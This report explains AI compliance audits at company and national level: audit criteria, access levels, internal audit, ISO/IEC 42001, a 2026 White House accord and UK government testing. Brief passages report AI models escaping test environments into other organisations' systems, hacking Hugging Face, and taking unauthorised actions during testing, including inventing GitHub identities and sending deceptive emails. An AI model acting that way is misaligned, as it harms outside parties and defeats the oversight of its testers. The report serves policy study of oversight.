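# AI compliance audits at company, national and international level: who should run them and what each can check

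## What an AI compliance audit is, and what the three levels mean

An AI compliance audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated rule, standard or commitment, ending in a reported finding. The idea comes from accounting, where investors wanted someone other than the managers to go through the books, and from safety inspection in factories, food production and aviation. At the company level, a company can use its own staff or hire an outside firm. At the national level, an authority can send its own inspectors or license private auditors. At the international level, some researchers want a system of audits modelled on arms control. Much of the debate about AI auditing is about which level should do what.

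### Audits and their neighbours

People use the word "audit" loosely. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, first published in 2023 by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), distinguishes compliance audits from several related activities. A compliance audit reviews whether a company follows its own policies or the law. An impact assessment tries to anticipate a system's effects on equality, human rights, data protection and similar matters. In certification, an independent body attests that a product, organisation or person has met an objective standard. An audit can lead to a certificate, but many do not. In EU law, an audit can also form part of a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

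An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might measure what share of hard virology questions a model answers correctly. The result becomes evidence for an audit only once someone has said what score would break which rule. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" more widely, for any analysis of a system or of the company that runs it. The audits they propose combine evaluation in this wider sense with verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true.

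Researchers also disagree about how much an audit covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a punitive check, after release, mainly on a system's outcomes. It reserves "assurance" for a friendlier check that also covers the development process. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) also places most audits after a system has come into use, but DSIT lists the compliance audit as usable at every stage from first scoping to retirement. The wider usage fits the EU's AI Act better. According to the summary in *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), the Act requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logs, and a company does much of that work before anyone uses the product.

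### Two cases

For example, a US company trains a general-purpose model, the EU's legal term for a model that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. A software firm adds instructions, a scoring formula and an interface for recruiters, and sells the result as a CV-screening tool that ranks job applicants. Employers in Germany and New York City use it. EU law calls the software firm the tool's provider and the employers its deployers. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, and New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions.

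The other case is a claim by a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, that its safeguards stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Those safeguards might include training the model to refuse, filters that scan questions and answers, and staff who close suspicious accounts. Outsiders have little information for checking the claim. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold details of their biological threat models because publishing them could help an attacker.

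### The criterion

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists what makes a check more than an opinion: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Applied to AI, this list gives an audit five parts: a criterion, an object, evidence, an auditor and a reader.

The criterion is what the auditor checks the organisation against. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allows statutes, published standards and the organisation's own policies, separately or together, in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). An audit against a weak criterion is of little use, however careful the auditor is. For example, if a developer claims only to have thought about safety before release, people learn little when an auditor confirms it. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues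 want auditors to check companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim "Our safeguards stop help with biological weapons" falls short on several of these. It leaves out whether the user is a student or a trained virologist, how many hours they spend trying to get round the filters, and how much more help they get than a library would give. Even with a clear measure, somebody has to set the pass mark. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, describe it as an open question whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%. The CV tool raises the same problem, because there are many tests for bias and it is unclear which of them suits which use.

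### The object

Jakob Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits from process audits, a distinction Kim and colleagues also use. A technology-oriented audit examines an AI system's properties and capabilities, while a process audit examines the company's governance and quality management, such as who signs off a release or what happens after an incident report. Mökander argues that an effective audit has to link the two, and that researchers in the two camps rarely talk to each other.

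*Auditing large language models* (2023) applies the distinction to three layers of audit. Governance audits examine processes, while model audits and application audits examine performance. For the CV tool, a governance audit would examine how the US developer, and perhaps the software firm too, chooses data and tests new versions. A model audit would test the general-purpose model by itself. An application audit would feed CVs into the finished tool and compare the scores of, for example, men and women. The results can differ because a model with little measurable bias can be combined with a scoring formula that marks people down for career breaks.

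Faults also arise where a system's parts meet, at what Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) call integration sites in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. The CV tool has one where the general-purpose model's summary of a CV enters the ranking formula, and another where a recruiter accepts or overrides the ranking. Few people measure anything at these sites. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. An auditor may have good reason to leave something out, but should disclose this in the report. When a team audited the hiring platform Pymetrics, it covered only one product, and wrote in its 2021 paper that defining what it was not auditing was as important as defining what it was.

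### The evidence

The evidence for a process audit is mostly staff interviews and documents such as policies, board minutes and incident reports. An audit of the technology depends heavily on how much access the auditor has to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the usual scale of access.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to run a set of test questions or to try by hand to get the model to bypass its safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including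 its weights (the numbers set by training) and internal computations. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to see whether a dormant ability emerges. A company can also let an auditor run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results. An auditor can have extensive access of this kind without access to the weights, or vice versa. Definitions of white-box access vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure and source code but typically not the data. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement that it gave an auditor "white-box access" unless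 it lists what it provided. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

An auditor checking the biological weapons claim with black-box access cannot study the filters separately from the model behind them, so repeated refusals might come from a robust model or from a fragile one behind a strict filter. The kinds of access that Brundage and colleagues list include a version of the model with minimal safeguards, which lets the auditor find out what the model could tell an attacker if the safeguards failed.

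### The auditor and the reader

An internal audit is a check by employees who do not run the work they are checking. An external auditor comes from outside the company, regardless of who pays. ISO divides audits into three types. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party checks a supplier, as a German employer might check the software firm behind its CV tool. Third-party audits include certification, statutory and regulatory audits. A government inspector and a certification firm paid by the software company therefore both conduct third-party audits, so ISO's three types do not correspond to the three levels in this report.

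ICAEW requires the report to have at least one intended user other than the party responsible for the information being checked. Where managers run an operation and the board answers for the organisation, the board can be that user, so an internal check can meet ICAEW's definition. Verma and colleagues note, however, that companies rarely share the findings of internal audits with the public. Brundage and colleagues propose two versions of each report, a full one for the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted one for everyone else. The report would also carry a grade on their scale of AI Assurance Levels, which shows how much confidence the audit supports.

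### What "level" means

The level of an audit is the level of the body that commissions it, receives its findings and can act on them. Sometimes one body does all of this, as when a national authority sends inspectors, reads their report and fines the company. More often, different bodies write the standard, do the checking, pay for the audit and have the power to punish the company.

| Audit | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who pays | Who can punish |
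|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit of the CV tool in New York | The city | An independent private auditor | The employer or the software firm | The city |
| Certification of the software firm under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI | International standards bodies | A private certification firm | The software firm | The certification firm, by withdrawing the certificate |
| Audit of the safeguard claim against the developer's own safety policy | The developer | An external auditor | The developer | The developer's board; a state only where a law covers the claim |

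The government sets the rule and the penalties for the New York audit, while private parties carry out and fund the checking. The certification applies an international standard, but no international body carries out inspections or can impose fines.

Proposals to move AI auditing to "the national level" are ambiguous in the same way. They can mean that the state sets the standards, employs the inspectors, funds the audits or imposes the penalties, and an argument for one of these may not support the others. For example, the concern that auditors go easy on the clients who pay them is a reason to change the funding, but whether the state should also write the technical standard depends on who has the expertise.

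### How mature the practice is

The most recent measure of how far AI auditing has come is an August 2026 scoping review (a survey that maps what a literature contains) by Davis and colleagues. They started from 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that treat system integration as a core part of an AI audit. Their benchmark was aerospace, where an audit needs an independent external auditor, a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults. The selection rules guaranteed that the documents met the third requirement, but the literature did badly on the other two. Most of the audits lacked an independent external auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. Over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds proposed an audit method without applying an existing one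 (65.5% in the results, "over 66%" in the discussion). Davis and colleagues conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

The figures come from searches made in November 2024, mainly of academic databases, that left out ISO's own standards. Academics have more reason to publish a new framework than to report the routine use of an old one, and the figures include little about what auditing firms do for clients.

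The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and calls the quality of their goods and services "currently unclear". Some organisations issue certificates of competence, but none is accredited by UKAS, the national body that confirms whether certifiers and testers are competent and impartial. Assurance firms also told officials that clients do not give them enough information. The government considered accrediting the firms but judged the market too immature. It chose to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and suggested starting professional certification with auditing, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the market.

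## The case for audits run by the company and auditors it hires

People who favour company-level audits argue that the company has the evidence. A frontier developer holds the training data, logs, unreleased model versions and incident reports, and it employs the people who remember why a filter was changed. Its staff already have the white-box and outside-the-box access that an outside auditor must negotiate for. They can also start work on the day a problem appears, alongside the engineers who can fix it.

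A company can also check a model before anyone outside has seen it. Problems arise before release, when developers test new models and often use them for their own work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents. An authority that inspects products already on the market would find such faults too late.

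A developer can also show secret material to its own auditors, or to a hired firm under a confidentiality agreement. This includes the biological threat models it withholds from the public and the questions that still get past its filters. Outsiders can be given access on such terms too, as when the evaluator METR worked from internal Anthropic data in autumn 2026.

For the CV-screening tool, the main argument for internal audits is that they can be frequent. The software firm may change its scoring formula every week, and an outside auditor who comes once a year sees only one version. The firm's own staff can compare the scores of men and women on every version.

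A company can therefore make checks that outsiders would struggle to make. How well it makes them depends on the audit method, whom the auditors answer to, and what happens to unfavorable findings.

### How an internal audit works

The best-known method comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google. At the time, most published audits of AI came from academics and journalists who tested systems already in use. Raji and colleagues wanted companies to find faults before releasing a system. Their audit borrows tools from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

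In scoping, the auditors write down what the system is for, whom it could affect and which principles it has to meet. For the CV tool, this is when they should ask whether the software should rank applicants at all, or only pick out those who lack a required licence.

During mapping, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They might learn that nobody is responsible for the step between the CV summary and the ranking formula.

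The auditors then use a checklist to collect documents, including a model card, which sets out a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from. Auditors can also learn from missing documents, because a team that never recorded the origin of its training data will have trouble explaining a bias in it later.

The auditors start testing only after this groundwork. They run the system, try to make it fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles they chose during scoping, agree on repairs with the engineers, and write a summary report. The documents from every stage go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that a later reader can trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

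Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with two invented clients. One is a photo-booth company that wants a camera to fire when people smile. The audit might lead it to train on more varied faces and to let customers choose whether to switch the feature on. The other client wants a tool that screens families for child abuse, and they suggest the audit could stall or end that project. The examples make the steps clear, but they are not evidence that a real company would cancel a product, because an invented one loses no revenue by doing so. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and they warn that audits can turn into reputation management.

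The method also dates from a time when most AI systems were built for a single task. Scoping an audit is much harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything people will do with it. A developer can partly address this by auditing one hazard at a time, such as help with biological weapons.

### The three lines model

A good method is of little use if the auditors report to the manager whose product they are auditing. Banks and many other large companies deal with this through the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors gave its present name in 2020. The first line is the people who build and run a product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who monitor those risks and advise and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether everyone else's arrangements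 work and reports to the board.

At the developer with the biological safeguards, the first line would be the engineers who train the model to refuse and run the filters, and the second would be a risk team that judges how much help the model can safely give. Internal audit would check, without repeating either job, that both were done as agreed. For example, it would check whether the filter now running is the one the risk team approved, and whether anyone has switched it off.

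Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that frontier AI developers should have internal auditors, partly because dangerous capabilities can emerge in a model unnoticed, a released model is hard to control, and frontier models can spread quickly. He adds that these developers do not seem to follow best practices in risk governance from other industries. Internal auditors could find risk controls that exist on paper but do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk than management would, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

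The link to the board matters because a company can know about a danger and still not act on it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Staff had reportedly raised these concerns months before the models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. If the report is right, an internal auditor with direct access to the board could have carried the warning past the executives, although the board would still have had to listen.

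Schuett grants that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individuals who can recognise bad practices. Banking gives some reason to take these limits seriously, because banks had all three lines of defence and still had scandals. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) trace the failures to risk-takers with the wrong incentives, second-line staff who lacked independence or expertise, and internal auditors who assessed risks poorly. They propose treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line that works closely with internal audit. Internal auditors are also employees, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said they feared that people there would become less willing to disagree openly.

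### What an ISO certificate covers

A company can hire a certification firm to show outsiders that it has policies, roles and routines for directing its AI work, which together are called a management system. The main standard for these systems is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

To earn the certificate, the software firm behind the CV tool needs an AI policy and people responsible for carrying it out. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, conduct internal audits, report the results to management and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the firm must justify leaving any of them out. The certifier first reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It normally returns every year for a smaller check and repeats the full audit after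 three years.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the certifier to test a model, and it sets no pass mark for accuracy, bias or dangerous capabilities. If the CV tool gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, the firm may well keep its certificate while the tool goes on ranking applicants, provided the firm has identified the problem, recorded it and planned a repair. Likewise, a certifier can confirm that a frontier developer has a procedure for testing its filters, but a determined user may still get past them. The certified organisation also defines the certificate's scope, so a buyer should check which products and offices it covers.

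ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, which already forbids them to work as consultants on such systems. The newer standard also requires audit teams to be competent in AI and sets rules for calculating how much time an audit needs. For an employer in Germany that cannot audit its supplier, a certificate from a firm that meets these requirements is useful evidence about the supplier's routines, but the employer still has to find out separately how the tool treats applicants.

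### The White House Accord

The most prominent attempt at company-level auditing began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, though the White House's December list has SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

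The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. First, it will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking into systems. Second, it will empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and any problems are fixed. Third, it will have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls. Fourth, it will have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports.

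The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws or regulations, and that they would take the steps either way.

The design is close to the three lines model with an external auditor added, except that the internal team must both confirm that the controls work and make sure problems are fixed. Internal auditors normally take no part in fixing problems, because they would later have to judge their own work. A company could solve this by splitting the team in two, which the accord permits but does not require.

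The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and as Duball notes, nobody announced a way to enforce it. The White House published the first deadlines on the evening of 3 December, the day company representatives met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The table combines the accounts in Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), which adds the roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

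| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What the commitment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How far the team is independent of management |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process and timeline for internal controls | When the controls must be fully working |
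| 31 December 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | Who judges whether they are good enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

In the White House statement, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement from a Reuters report. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, rather than individually.

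### What the accord leaves open

The dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and which one. But the deadline covers only the hiring and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, let the work run through 2027 and release several models in the meantime without missing a deadline.

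The accord also does not define an auditor. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticised this in *Schellman CEO* (2026), a Fortune article published a month before the deadlines came out. She welcomes the accord but objects that it has no rules on who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. In one of her examples, a firm accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The problem would be worse if the same firm had helped to design the controls.

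Desai has a commercial interest in this, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and stricter rules on who may audit would favour firms that already have accreditation. Anthropic, one of the signatories, is also a client. It announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Desai is still right that the accord lacks the definitions, as anyone can confirm by reading its single page. Her remedies deserve more caution. She asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". ISO/IEC 42006 and the standard it builds on already offer much of this for audits of management systems, but much less for an auditor who has to decide whether a model could help someone culture a virus. Desai says that technical evaluators and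 assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

Another difficulty is that the companies hire their auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. The auditors therefore take the job before the standards they will audit against exist, and the companies then write those standards and decide how demanding they will be. The six companies could reduce the problem by agreeing on a common standard at their regular meetings and publishing it, so that outsiders could at least see what a pass means.

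The companies have also changed how they describe the auditor's role. In September they promised an outside assessment of whether their controls operate as intended. In their December statement, they said an internal team and an external auditor would "monitor model safety". Monitoring is a continuous task and part of running the controls, so an auditor who does it would need to have that work audited too. The change may just be loose drafting, but the contracts the companies sign this month will have to specify which role the auditor has.

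Even under the September wording, the auditor checks controls. A developer's monitoring might work as designed and still miss a danger it wasn't designed to catch. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire either an organisation that tests models directly or one that reads procedures.

### The administration's answer

The administration replies that the companies can police themselves. Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen, and told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get into these complex models. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president supported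 working with AI companies instead of regulating them when he spoke at the launch.

Trump's remark about complexity is the access argument from the start of this section, and it has some merit. But it also counts against the accord's external auditor, who is an outsider trying to examine the models. An external audit is a formality unless outsiders can understand the models, and if they can, given enough access and time, complexity is no reason to leave the checking to the companies.

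Speed is a better argument. The companies went from signing to dated commitments in about nine weeks, without a bill or treaty. Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump opposed. An agreement between governments would take even longer, because they would first have to agree on what inspectors may see. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year or two can reasonably prefer a weak audit in January to a strong one in 2030. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also calls the framework a positive step in many ways but considers other questions unanswered.

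The argument is weaker if the voluntary audit replaces a stronger one instead of preparing for it. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord "a start".

How good a start this is depends partly on who can read the results. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The stated aims include giving customers and the public confidence, but none of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's report or send it to the government. A board that receives a bad report in 2027 can order fixes, delay a release or do neither, and people outside the company may never learn which it chose.

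## The case for audits run by national authorities

People who want national authorities to audit AI argue that only a state can compel access to evidence, use classified information about threats, stop a release and answer to voters for the result. A company's board can't ignore a legal order to hand over documents or withdraw a product the way it can ignore a bad audit report.

A law can give inspectors the right to request more information than a hired auditor's contract allows. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) found in *Public vs Private Bodies* that US authorities overseeing aircraft, medical devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants can already get information on demand, even when they don't suspect a breach.

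Governments also have intelligence about threats that they cannot share with a company. Whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon depends on what that person already knows and where they are stuck. An intelligence service may know this about a particular group. Government testers with security clearances could ask the model about the step the group is missing, while the developer's own testers would have to guess it.

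A state can also keep a model off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively withdrew Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models by putting export controls on them. Officials worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. An auditor hired by Anthropic could not have forced the company to withdraw them.

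One argument for national audits is that the people harmed when an audit fails can hold the government to account. If a model passes an audit and then helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the patients can vote against the government, but they have no contract with the auditor and no vote on the developer's board.

### Which audits the state should run

The case for national audits doesn't require officials to do every audit themselves. Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the Hertie School in Berlin compared nine existing auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU, to find a way to divide the work. For each regime, they recorded who develops the audit's rules and methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

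They also rated each industry as low, medium or high on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how badly the industry could harm outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. The other three are how far a few firms dominate the market, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much public attention the risks get.

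The table gives the average rating for each industry, where 1 is low and 3 is high, and the number of public staff who work on audits. The last column shows how many staff an AI authority would have if it employed as many per dollar of industry revenue. Stein and colleagues used $25 billion as the 2024 revenue of the US generative AI industry to calculate this.

| Auditing regime | Average rating | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to the AI industry |
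|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and their software | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
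| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Annual reports of public companies | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies do more of the auditing in industries where failure would do serious harm and a few firms dominate. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, they help develop the audit, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses the auditors, because there are too many different devices for officials to test each one.

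Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step logic for choosing an auditor:

1. **Criticality.** If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, or the evidence is secret or costly to check, the auditor should be a public body or someone the state appoints. A company should pick its own auditor only where people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
2. **Efficiency.** The next consideration is who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them, and how many audits there will be. A large number of audits without sensitive evidence is a reason to use private firms.
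3. **Suitable auditors.** Policymakers then choose the type of auditor that has the qualities the first two steps call for, such as independence or the ability to take on a lot of work quickly.

They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests of frontier AI models for critical risks, such as threats to national security. The testing team could combine officials, state-appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and black-box tests such as standard sets of questions. The state would accredit these firms, set quality standards and penalise poor work.

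Under this division, public testers would check the claim that a model's safeguards prevent it from helping with biological weapons, and a private firm could check who approves the developer's releases. The study does not cover audits of finished products, but under its second step private firms would probably audit the CV-screening tool too, because employers use many such tools and little about them is secret.

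### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of audit staff. They also asked eleven experts from AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work it takes to audit a single model. If the risks prove to be high, the experts estimated, reviewing a developer's quality management would require one to three people for two to eight weeks. Having specialists try to draw dangerous chemical or biological knowledge out of the model would require 10 to 100 people for a month.

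The estimate of hundreds is more believable than the figures behind it, which Stein and colleagues call rough approximations. Scaling by revenue turns 40 nuclear cybersecurity staff into as many as 2,000, mostly because the market for nuclear cybersecurity is tiny. The same calculation with today's AI revenues would give a much larger number, although there are still only a few frontier developers to audit.

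The study also records who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that an industry may have public inspectors because of a political fight decades ago. Some of their measures are crude. For example, they judge how uncertain an industry's risks are partly by how many pages of ISO standards it has.

Most importantly, they could not settle how critical AI is. Their average rating for it ranges from 1.7, lower than for the cybersecurity of defence contractors, to 2.86, higher than for nuclear plants. Someone who accepts the low figure has little reason to want public testers. Since 2024, government testing has produced evidence for a higher rating, at least where cyberattacks are concerned.

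### What Britain's testers do

Much of this evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023. According to its *About* page, it is a research organisation within DSIT, the government's science and technology department. It is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill. They still call it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

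In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes significant improvement by Anthropic's model on simulated attacks that take many steps. A month later, the institute tested a newer version on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The newer version completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

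The AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend.

These results are valuable, but they come from evaluations, and no law or published standard specifies which score should keep a model off the market.

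Government testing also has risks. In late July, UK AISI ran cyber tests on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and key safeguards off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the 122 test runs. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute found no real-world harm and is building new network controls and live monitoring. A law that gave public testers more powerful models would also have to set safety rules for the testers.

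### The US order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave US agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

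A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, may get the model before the public does, and the government would get it earlier still, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A developer could also offer much less than 30 days.

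The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models, and it doesn't specify what test result would make a model unfit for release. The government uses the benchmark to select the models it would like to examine, not to judge whether they are safe.

The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. The next day, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026).

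Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people close to the talks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, and even the developer's own staff would have limited access. These restrictions could help with the risks of internal use, which tests before public release usually miss.

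Smaller developers complain that officials discussed the framework with only a handful of companies. Some of these developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the framework appears to leave such models out. That spares them the work of a review, but they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The framework also seems to leave out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most.

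### Testing by consent

A developer that can refuse a test can also bargain over its terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in the US scheme if major developers do not take part, if the government defines covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A developer that wanted to hide a dangerous model would not volunteer it for testing, but an authority with audit powers could choose which developer to examine and when.

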